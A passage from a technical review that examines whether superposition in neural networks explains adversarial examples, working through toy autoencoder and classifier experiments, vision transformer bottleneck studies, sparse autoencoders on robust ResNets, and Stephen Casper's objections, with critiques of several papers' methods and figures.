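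With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this average is at least 5. At that minimum, the feature itself accounts for 1 and the other 99 features for 4, an overlap of about 0.2 each. Suppose an ordinary input contains five of these other features at strength 0.5, so its length is 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.1. Their contributions have different signs and partly cancel, so they typically shift the reading by about 0.2 × 0.5 × √5 ≈ 0.22. An attacker who leaves feature $j$ alone but changes all 99 others slightly can shift the reading by √4 = 2 times the length of the perturbation. A perturbation a tenth as long as the input can therefore shift the reading as much as the whole input does.

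Sparsity protects the network on ordinary inputs because few features are active and their overlaps aren't coordinated. The network can also learn a negative bias that cancels interference of the usual size. Gorton and Lewis point out that this bias works only while the total interference stays within bounds, and that an attacker can exceed them by coordinating many small activations. They call the attacker's total arbitrarily large, which is true only without a budget. Under a fixed ℓ2 budget, the square root above limits the total.

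### Why a network accepts interference

Elhage and colleagues studied this in an autoencoder that squeezes a list of features $x$ through a narrow layer and tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by the importance the experimenter assigns to each feature.

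Without the ReLU, the network never represents more features than it has dimensions, because the interference from an extra feature always outweighs the benefit of representing it. With the ReLU, negative interference is harmless when only one feature is active, and a negative bias removes small positive interference too.

The simplest case is an antipodal pair, two features that share one dimension with weights 1 and −1. The network recovers each feature correctly when the other is absent, but if both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, exactly one is present in 9.5% of inputs and both in only 0.25%, so the network does better to get the rare combination wrong than to give up a feature. If each is present half the time, both are present in a quarter of inputs, and sharing a dimension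 helps much less. Elhage and colleagues found antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, as well as features arranged in triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

### Vulnerability and features per dimension

To measure vulnerability, Elhage and colleagues attacked these autoencoders with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse data, because nearly all the outputs were in the flat part of the ReLU, where the gradient is zero. So they used the weights to calculate the best ℓ2 perturbation against each output, and kept the one that did the most damage.

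As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable as a network without it, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The calculation above suggests why. The loss squares each error, and the squared effect of the best attack on a reading averages at least the number of features per dimension. The match is only approximate, because the calculation ignores the ReLU and the attack's effect on all the other outputs. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

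Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment by training 30 networks with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. They varied sparsity across the networks, from every feature always being present to each being present a tenth of the time. Their main attack adds a little random noise, to get past the flat parts of the ReLUs, and then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. When they used the attack of Elhage and colleagues instead, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

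Gorton and Lewis print their measure of superposition as $\lVert W \rVert_F^2 / n$, where $n$ is the number of features. The divisor should be the number of hidden dimensions, as in Elhage and colleagues. If a network with 20 hidden dimensions represents 40 of 100 features with directions of length one, the squared norm is 40 and the correct value is 40/20 = 2 features per dimension. The printed formula gives 40/100 = 0.4. Gorton and Lewis take any value above 1 as proof of superposition, but the printed formula cannot exceed 1 when the directions have length one.

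Under the gradient attack, vulnerability departs from the trend, dropping where the networks switch to antipodal pairs and then rising again. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the drop, but conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others with a similar number of features per dimension. The calculation for a single reading does not predict the drop, since the number under the square root is 1.5 for three features arranged in a triangle and 2 for an antipodal pair. The attack may be partly responsible, because a single gradient step only accounts for outputs whose ReLU is on at the starting point, and in an antipodal pair an active feature keeps its partner's output off.

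### Does changing the sparsity isolate superposition?

Researchers can change the amount of superposition in these networks only indirectly, by varying the sparsity of the data, which changes how many features the network represents. Varying the sparsity also changes the data on which they measure vulnerability.

The budget, for example, is a tenth of the typical input length, which falls as features become rarer. When all 100 features are present, the typical length is √(100/3) ≈ 5.8 and the budget is 0.58. When each feature is present a tenth of the time, the typical length is √(10/3) ≈ 1.8 and the budget is 0.18. The comparison network also differs in more than its lack of overlaps. When all features are equally important and always present, training does not favour individual features, and Elhage and colleagues note that the network represents arbitrary directions instead.

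Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the evaluation data change, but argue that this should weaken the upward trend they report. With fewer active features, fewer ReLUs are on, and a perturbation has fewer ways to affect the output. The smaller budget should also reduce the damage. The change in data alone is therefore unlikely to produce the trend, but it could still affect the trend's size, so the threefold rise does not isolate the effect of superposition.

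The algebra separates the effect of superposition from that of sparsity better than the experiment does. Once training has fixed the feature directions, the largest possible shift in a reading before the ReLU depends only on their overlaps and the perturbation budget, not on how sparse the data are. An experiment could separate the effects better by keeping the data and the absolute budget the same and changing the number of hidden dimensions. Gorton and Lewis instead changed superposition through adversarial training, which let them compare networks at the same sparsity.

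### What adversarial training changes in the toy model

They trained a second set of networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the robust networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. An attack on the ordinary network activated many interfering features, while clean and attacked inputs looked similar in the robust network.

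Vulnerability depends on more than the number of features. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their superposition level would predict, although their features formed very similar geometric arrangements to those in ordinary networks. Adversarial training does not easily remove superposition altogether. In a brief earlier attempt, Elhage and colleagues needed attacks of 80% of the input length to do so. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that the number of features can even rise in trained networks.

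*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* examines which features the robust toy networks drop. It uses the same sizes, 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counts a feature as dropped if its weight vector is shorter than 0.01. Robust networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, and most of the remaining interference was antipodal. However, the paper chose those levels because they lie in the range where robust networks consistently drop more features, so the results do not show how general the effect is.

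A second experiment used 30 "robust" features, multiplied by 6, and 70 "non-robust" features, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

This result mostly follows from the sizes chosen for the attack and the features. The attack budget is about 1, a tenth of the average input length, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore change a weak feature by several times its largest natural value. Because the network's target is still the clean input, passing on the attacker's change adds more error than representing the feature removes. This would be true even if every feature had its own dimension and there were no interference.

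Adversarial training can therefore reduce superposition for a reason unrelated to interference, which weakens the argument that this reduction makes the network robust. The weak features also don't meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, because there are no labels for them to predict. The paper acknowledges that its version is only an approximation.

### An attack derived from the class directions

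An autoencoder has no classes, so its errors under attack are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier in which they are. The input is a list of numbers in blocks, one block for each class, and each number is a piece of evidence for that class. The true class is the one with the largest total. The network has two linear layers with a bottleneck between them:

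$$h = W_e\,x, \qquad z = W_d\,h.$$

$W_e$ encodes the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and row $w_c^\top$ of $W_d$ maps this encoding to the logit of class $c$. The networks, trained on sparse inputs, reached more than 95% accuracy. A simple sum defines the true class, so Stevinson and colleagues could recompute the true class after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's predicted class changed and the true class did not.

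The best ℓ2 attack follows in a few steps. To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker wants to increase $z_k - z_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta = \big\langle W_e^\top (w_k - w_j),\ \delta \big\rangle .$$

For a fixed length of $\delta$, an inner product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. Hence

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

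Entry $i$ of the attack is proportional to $v_i^\top w_k - v_i^\top w_j$, where $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_e$. The attacker raises inputs that overlap more with the target class than with the source class, lowers those that overlap more with the source class, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the trained networks, each input's direction was close to the direction that reads its class, so these dot products measure interference between classes.

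The formula covers one pair of classes. If a third class has a high logit, the attacker must overcome that one too, which may change the best perturbation.

### Five classes in two dimensions

Suppose five classes share two dimensions, with directions of length one at intervals of 72 degrees. Each class has one input, and the network uses the same direction to encode an input and to read its class. Neighbouring classes have an inner product of 0.31, and the others −0.81. Take the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1), whose true class is 1, and let the target be class 2. The best attack is proportional to

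$$(-0.69,\ 0.69,\ 1.12,\ 0,\ -1.12).$$

The perturbation changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5 the most, although neither is the source or the target. Class 3 is next to class 2 and far from class 1, so more evidence for class 3 raises the logit of class 2 and lowers that of class 1. Class 5 is next to class 1, and reducing its evidence has the same effect on the difference between the two logits. Class 4 is equally far from classes 1 and 2, so its evidence does not change. The table shows the result for a perturbation of length 0.08.

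| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.674 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.430 | 0.535 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.148 | −0.343 | −0.222 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.747 | −0.747 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.052 | −0.119 | −0.239 |

The network now predicts class 2, although there is still much more evidence for class 1. Classes 3 and 5 account for 72% of the change in the difference between the logits for classes 1 and 2. If the attacker could change only the evidence for classes 1 and 2, the prediction would not flip until the perturbation reached a length of 0.14, when the evidence for the two classes would be equal. The vulnerability in this example therefore comes entirely from the unrelated classes.

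If each class instead has its own dimension, all five directions are at right angles and the logits equal the evidence. The best attack is then proportional to (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The model's answer changes only when class 2 has more evidence than class 1, which is also when the true class changes, so no adversarial example exists, however large the perturbation.

The two-dimensional network also makes such errors without an attacker. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) belongs to class 1, but the evidence for class 3 adds to the logit of class 2, so the network predicts class 2. These errors hardly affect accuracy on sparse data, because three classes seldom have evidence at once. The attacker moves a correctly classified input into a region where the network already misclassifies inputs.

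Gorton and Lewis use the same idea to explain why perturbations look like noise. In their account, the attack changes many features whose only connection to the target is that their directions overlap with it. They also suggest that a new network can learn real classes from attacked images with wrong labels because the perturbations still contain combinations of useful features. The example is consistent with this: averaged over the four possible source classes, an attack towards class 2 raises the evidence for class 2 by about 0.49 times the length of the perturbation, and the evidence for its two neighbours by only 0.15 times that length. A new network could learn something about class 2 from such inputs, though Gorton and Lewis did not run the relabelling experiment on their toy models.

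### How closely PGD matches the formula

Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks at each of three sizes and attacked them using ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 0.2. They then measured the cosine similarity between each successful perturbation and the vector given by the formula.

| Classes | Hidden dimensions | Similarity to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

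Random directions had a similarity of 0.00, but this is a weak comparison because in a linear network any perturbation that moves the answer from one class to another must have a positive inner product with the predicted direction. The high values are also unsurprising, because a linear network almost guarantees agreement with PGD.

They repeated the test with a bias and a ReLU on the outputs and again got 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger networks. This adds little, because the bottleneck is still linear and each output is linear while its ReLU is on. Attacks that do not use the gradient directly are more informative. SPSA, for example, estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing the outputs. With 90 classes and a budget of 0.1, similarity to the formula was 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for the Square Attack, compared with 0.97 for PGD. The Square Attack, which tries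 random changes, therefore still tends towards the predicted direction, but much less closely than PGD.

The comparison shows that the class directions determine the attack in this network, as the algebra implies. The formula gives the best attack with or without superposition, so the comparison does not show that superposition is needed. The evidence for superposition is that the attack changes inputs belonging to unrelated classes, and that these changes let it succeed before the true class changes.

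### When attacks transfer

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if correlations between features largely determine how a network arranges those features. Networks trained on similar data would then have similar interference, and the same perturbation would work on all of them.

The formula makes this precise. Suppose a second network has the same directions as the first, but rotated by an orthogonal matrix $Q$. Its best attack is

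$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j),$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. The attack depends on the angles between directions, and a rotation leaves these unchanged.

If a second network arranges the classes differently, the same attack can have the opposite effect. Suppose the positions of classes 3 and 5 are swapped in the five-class example. More evidence for class 3 or less evidence for class 5 now helps class 1 and hurts class 2. The earlier perturbation of length 0.08 therefore increases the lead of class 1 from 0.14 to 0.20, making the second network more certain of the right answer.

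Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing how the inputs are correlated. The inputs were independent in one condition, classes were active together in pairs in another, and in the third the classes formed a circle on which neighbours tended to be active together. For each condition, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights. In each of the 45 pairs of networks, they compared the angles between class directions and tested whether attacks made on one network also worked on the other.

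| Correlations in the input | Similarity of angles, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity of angles, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Circle | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

Stronger correlations leave the network fewer good ways to arrange the classes, and attacks transfer more often as the arrangements become more alike. This is the best direct support for the account, which predicts both when transfer should succeed and when it should fail. However, the conditions differ in more than geometry. When neighbouring classes are active together, the evidence for each may often be about equally strong, so even an imprecise perturbation could fool a second network. Comparing similar and dissimilar pairs of networks within one condition would rule this out.

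### Removing the bottleneck

When the networks had as many hidden dimensions as classes, they learned directions at right angles to each other, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tested. The orthogonal version of the five-class example predicts this result.

They also measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 while keeping the number of hidden dimensions fixed and adding classes.

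| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension seem to contradict the finding of no successful attacks. The two results are compatible if the accuracy figures also count as errors inputs that the network got wrong before the attack, or perturbations that changed the true class, but Stevinson and colleagues do not explain the difference. The steep fall along each row supports their account, but adding classes also means that more of them can come close to the true class, which could lower robust accuracy independently of interference. Width also matters, because the wider network is clearly more robust at the same ratio when there are two or more classes per dimension.

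Adversarial examples also depend on how the directions are arranged. Barsbey and colleagues linked vulnerability to how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in a few directions, but two layers that stretch their inputs by the same amounts can still have different adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both networks. Class 3 points along (1, 1) in one network and along (1, −1) in the other, scaled to length one. In the first network, class 3 overlaps equally with classes 1 and 2, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the class 3 input. In the second, the attack changes the class 3 input most. The two encoders have the same singular values, but a perturbation of the same length can change the difference between the logits of classes 1 and 2 √2 times as much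 in the second network.

In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts. This intervention changes the geometry more directly than the others do, without adding classes or making the data sparser. It tests which inputs an attack changes, but not how large a perturbation the attacker needs.

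## Does superposition explain attacks on trained image classifiers?

In the toy classifier, adversarial examples disappeared once every class had its own dimension. Trained image classifiers are harder to test because many nonlinear layers separate the pixels from the classes, nobody has a full list of the features, and no known method changes the amount of superposition throughout a network without changing anything else. Stevinson and colleagues avoid these problems by changing only the last layer, where the features are the classes themselves and the weights give their directions. Gorton and Lewis instead compare ordinary networks with robust ones, using SAEs to estimate how much superposition each contains.

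### Narrowing the last layer of a vision transformer

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 12 layers and a 384-dimensional internal representation. They inserted a linear layer with only $m$ dimensions before the output layer. The output layer receives only the activations $h$ of this inserted layer and computes the logit of class $c$ as $z_c = w_c^\top h$. They trained five networks for each value of $m$ and attacked them with ℓ∞ PGD, using 50 steps and a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

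The toy formula predicts how an attack changes each input number, but a pixel does not belong to a class. So they compare two lists that have one entry per class. The input-space profile is

$$a_c = \Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} \delta ,$$

the amount by which the perturbation would change the logit of class $c$ if the network were linear around the clean image. The latent profile is

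$$r_c = w_c^\top (w_t - w_s),$$

where $s$ is the original class and $t$ the class that the network predicts after the attack. It needs only the output weights, and it is positive for classes whose directions overlap more with $t$ than with $s$. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed up the logit for ship and pushed down the logit for horse, as the latent profile predicted.

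For every successful attack, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two lists. They left out classes $s$ and $t$, because any attack lowers $s$ and raises $t$. The overlap in the table is the average absolute cosine similarity between two class directions.

| Dataset | Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation of profiles | Overlap | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 58.7% |
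| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 70.2% |

Over the same range of ratios, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.33 on Tiny-ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.18 on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The trend also held at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, although the gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed. At 8/255, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.78 with two dimensions and 0.30 with ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference between classes governs the structure of attacks, more strongly in narrower layers.

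### How much correlation does a narrow layer force?

The two profiles are less independent than they look. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the bottleneck activations with respect to the pixels. The gradient of logit $c$ is then $J^\top w_c$, so

$$a_c = w_c^\top (J\delta), \qquad r_c = w_c^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

Both profiles come from multiplying the same class directions by a vector in the bottleneck. For the input-space profile, that vector is $J\delta$, which is, to first order, the change the perturbation causes in the bottleneck. For the latent profile, it is $w_t - w_s$. The correlation therefore depends on how closely these two vectors align.

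In two dimensions they have little room to differ. The overlap of 0.61 in the first row is what ten directions spaced evenly around a circle would have. A successful attack also has to raise the target's logit relative to the source's, which normally puts $J\delta$ within 90 degrees of $w_t - w_s$. If $J\delta$ is otherwise random and the classes are evenly spaced, the average correlation is about 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how far apart the two classes are. An attack with barely enough budget must move more directly, so its correlation would be even higher. The 0.89 should therefore be compared with a baseline well above zero.

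At the other end of the table, the definition lowers the correlation. When ten class directions are spread as far apart as possible in nine or more dimensions, every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/9, which is close in magnitude to the overlap of 0.12 in the ten-dimensional networks. In that arrangement, $w_c^\top w_t$ equals $w_c^\top w_s$ for every other class $c$, so the latent profile is zero except at $s$ and $t$. The correlation then measures only small departures from this arrangement, and it would fall as the layer widens whether or not interference made the network vulnerable.

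This does not dispose of the CIFAR-100 result. In 20 dimensions, a random movement on the correct side of the boundary would give a correlation below 0.2, and Stevinson and colleagues measured 0.61. Real attacks do move the bottleneck activations roughly along $w_t - w_s$. But that is also what gradient attacks are designed to do. The best small ℓ2 perturbation for raising $z_t - z_s$ is proportional to $J^\top(w_t - w_s)$, and it moves the activations by an amount proportional to

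$$J J^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

If the earlier layers are equally sensitive in all bottleneck directions, $JJ^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the two profiles match perfectly. A high correlation is thus evidence that the earlier layers are roughly equally sensitive in all these directions, but it does not measure how sensitive they are. Doubling $J$ would halve the size of the perturbation an attacker needs without changing the correlation.

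A suitable null test would compare the measured value with the same measurement for random bottleneck movements that also favour the target over the source, using the same trained class directions. Stevinson and colleagues use random weights as a baseline only to test whether networks trained from different starting weights arrange their classes alike. They find that the networks do, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation between the overlaps in different networks ranges from 0.80 to 0.99.

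### Narrower layers are not easier to attack

If interference in the last layer caused the vulnerability, networks with a narrow last layer should be easier to fool. In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 transformers' accuracy under attack and on images altered by ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects. The clean accuracies differ slightly from those above because they come from separate measurements. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies under attack.

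| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack | Correct images lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 85% |

They use these figures to answer the objection that a narrow layer merely makes a network weaker in general. As the layer narrows, accuracy on corrupted images falls along with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack is low at every width. They therefore argue that attacks exploit something more specific than low capacity.

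The same figures also fit poorly with Gorton and Lewis's own account. Going from ten dimensions to two raises the average overlap of the class directions fivefold, but the attack succeeds about equally often. In the toy classifier, the corresponding change took the network from no adversarial examples to many. The comparison is not decisive, because the attack succeeds on more than 80% of images in every case, which leaves little room for differences. A smaller attack budget might reveal some. Interference in earlier layers could also be responsible. Gorton and Lewis propose that an attacker can exploit overlaps in every layer in turn, with each layer passing its errors to the next. A network with a wide last layer could then still be vulnerable through superposition in other layers, but this would have to be tested separately.

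Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and they expect attacks to use whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. For image classifiers, their data support the more limited claim that the arrangement of the classes helps determine which other logits an attack moves.

### Other architectures, and networks without a bottleneck

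The two-dimensional transformer's poor accuracy, only 58.7% on clean images, is unlikely to explain the unusual structure of its attacks. In a replication with ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.5% with two dimensions and 97.2% with ten, and the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed at about 83% at all widths while the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15. MLP-Mixer, which mixes image patches with ordinary fully connected layers, showed the same trend on both datasets.

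With 20 dimensions on CIFAR-100, the class directions overlap by 0.16 on average in both the transformer and the ResNet-50, but the correlation is 0.61 in the transformer and 0.38 in the ResNet-50. The geometry of the last layer cannot account for this difference on its own, so the rest of the network also matters. Stevinson and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for either replication.

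Most classifiers have no artificial bottleneck, and many have more dimensions than classes in their last layer, but their activations may vary in only a few of those dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 without the extra layer and estimated the effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the representation. As they raised the weight decay (a standard penalty that keeps weights small) from 0.1 to 2.0, the effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that standard regularisation may inadvertently make models vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

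That conclusion goes beyond the measurements, which cover the correlation but not clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. The other experiments used the lowest weight decay, 0.1, at which interference predicts little about which other classes an attack affects. The correlation also rises unevenly, jumping from 0.40 to 0.68 as the number of effective dimensions falls from 10 to 9, which suggests that something besides the number of dimensions changed.

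Stevinson and colleagues found that transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 consistently place similar classes, such as cat and dog, close together. They also took a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet images, adapted it to CIFAR-10 until it was almost perfect, and added the bottleneck. The classes were then about equally spaced, but in a different order each time. They think that networks arrange classes by how easily they confuse them, and that a nearly perfect network has no confusions to guide the arrangement. If shared geometry explains transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these pretrained networks. This prediction seems to be untested, as Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in their toy models.

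### Sparse autoencoders on robust ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the output of each of the four stages of ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means ordinary training. Each SAE had eight times as many dictionary directions as the layer has dimensions. TopK SAEs, a kind that keeps a fixed number of directions active for each input, reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error, whether that number was 8, 16 or 32.

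Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition. In a network with more superposition, the SAE has more features to learn, and more of them are active on any one image. The directions are also packed more tightly, so the SAE has to either represent one strong feature as several others or leave out weak ones. They add that predicting a surprising result counts in favor of the hypothesis, even if someone can find another explanation afterwards.

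Gorton and Lewis describe the network as a ResNet-18 but give the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 and 2,048 as the final widths of the two networks. Either the network or the list of widths in Gorton and Lewis's paper is therefore wrong. This affects the interpretation because a final layer of 512 dimensions is a bottleneck for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while one of 2,048 is not.

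### Can reconstruction improve without less superposition?

Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the SAE's error. A lower effective dimension is one candidate. An SAE limited to a few active directions has low error when each input can be described with only a few directions, which can happen for reasons unrelated to overlap.

A layer whose features interfere can have a lower SAE error than one whose features do not. For example, two layers could each have 100 dimensions, with every feature present at the same strength in a fifth of inputs. The first layer represents 100 features at right angles to each other. About 20 are active at a time, so an SAE limited to 8 directions per input misses around 60% of the activation's squared length. The second layer represents 32 features as 16 antipodal pairs, so its activations stay within 16 dimensions. In an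 average input, only about five pairs are active without cancelling, and 8 directions are enough to reconstruct most inputs perfectly.

Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training the SAEs, which removes differences in scale but not the correlations between neurons that make the effective dimension low. It is not known whether adversarial training lowers the effective dimension of their ResNets. It did in Elimadi's language models, where SAE error also fell. One test would be to train SAEs on random data with the same variances and correlations as each network's activations. Such data contain no sparse features, so if the error were still lower for more robust networks, the original result would not be evidence about superposition.

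The two papers interpret a low effective dimension in opposite ways. For Stevinson and colleagues, fewer effective dimensions force the class directions to overlap and increase interference. Gorton and Lewis interpret the better SAE reconstruction of robust ResNets as a sign of less superposition. But if SAEs reconstruct these networks better because their effective dimension is lower, the same result would be a sign of more superposition by Stevinson and colleagues' reasoning. The contrary results in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* are another reason for caution.

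### More active features under attack

If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features that the clean image does not. Gorton and Lewis counted the active SAE features for 100,000 clean images, 100,000 FGSM images and 100,000 PGD images.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
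| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Under PGD, the number of active features in the last stage rises to 2.8 times its normal value, while under FGSM it rises by less than 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack can make better use of the interference that accumulates through the layers. In September 2025 they corrected a coding error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in the corresponding graph. The ratios they now state for PGD match the counts. For FGSM, they still state a ratio of about 1.3 through the first three stages, but in the counts it falls to 1.1 in the second stage and 1.03 in the third.

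The FGSM results are more important than Gorton and Lewis acknowledge. FGSM also makes networks misclassify images, though less often than PGD. If its successful images activate hardly any extra features in the last stage, a network can misclassify an image without many interfering features there. But most of the FGSM attacks may have failed, in which case the average tells us little about the successful ones. Gorton and Lewis do not report how often either attack succeeded, or count features separately for successful and failed attacks.

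The PGD figure has another possible explanation. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, which can drive the activations far beyond their normal range. More SAE features may then cross their thresholds because the activations are larger, or because the SAE was not trained on such activations. Attacking with the smallest perturbation that changes the answer would reduce the first problem. Comparing the result with random changes of the same size to the same layer's activations would help with both.

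### Can superposition explain everything about attacks?

Gorton and Lewis believe that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples and that, in theory, it is enough to explain every fact they know about such examples. One of the six facts they list is that adversarial examples exist in nearly all networks, which they attribute to nearly all networks packing features together. The toy models already suggested explanations for three others, namely the noisy look of perturbations, transfer between networks, and the relabelling result.

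The other two facts concern adversarial training. They argue that it lowers clean accuracy because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, and a network without superposition loses some of that capacity. They also argue that robust networks are easier to interpret because a neuron that no longer shares its direction with other features can represent one thing clearly. If this is right, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, but interpretability and robustness research have nearly the same goal.

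Each of these explanations is plausible, but each has a competitor. Ilyas and colleagues would say a robust network loses accuracy because it gives up fragile patterns that predict the label. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the clearer neurons to the removal of a faint mixture, in a model that has no superposition. We can't use the known facts to choose between these accounts, because all of them were designed to fit those facts.

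Superposition is also not necessary for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression classifier for 3s and 7s has no hidden layer and a single output direction, so it has no features in superposition, yet FGSM fools it on almost every image. A theory of why nearly every network has adversarial examples must also explain why the simplest ones do, although deep networks may fail for a different reason.

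### Casper's objections

Stephen Casper, who set the MNIST challenge, criticised the superposition account in 2023, before either image study appeared. He was reviewing the evidence on whether adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data or faults in the network, and he favoured the first explanation. He objected to the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues and to what those experiments imply for real networks.

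He pointed out that the experiments showed only a correlation between superposition and vulnerability. A network that has to learn more features may be more vulnerable simply because the attacker has more features to use. Stevinson and colleagues later largely answered this objection for toy models, finding that extra features did not help an attacker when their directions were at right angles.

Casper also objected to features per dimension as a measure because, in a ReLU network without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure without changing the predicted class. A commenter replied that Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder uses the same matrix to encode and decode, so its weights can't be rescaled without changing the output. Casper accepted this, and both agreed that the measure does not carry over to other kinds of network. This is one reason the image studies had to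 find substitutes.

His third concern was that software usually sets the size of a network's starting weights according to its width, which could affect robustness independently of superposition. This concern does not apply to Gorton and Lewis's toy experiments, where all networks had the same width and only the sparsity of the data varied.

The objection Casper considered most important concerns the shape of real networks. If narrower layers contain more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. But he cited *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, in which Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 residual networks, a family of convolutional networks that includes the ResNets, and found that deep, narrow ones were more robust.

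In a reply, Xander Davies questioned the first step. He would expect two networks with the same learned features and the same number of neurons to have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. He also asked how the rival view, that attacks exploit real patterns in the data, would explain the result. Casper answered that the comparison depends on whether one defines superposition for a whole network or for a single layer. To represent the same amount of information about an image, a thin layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide layer.

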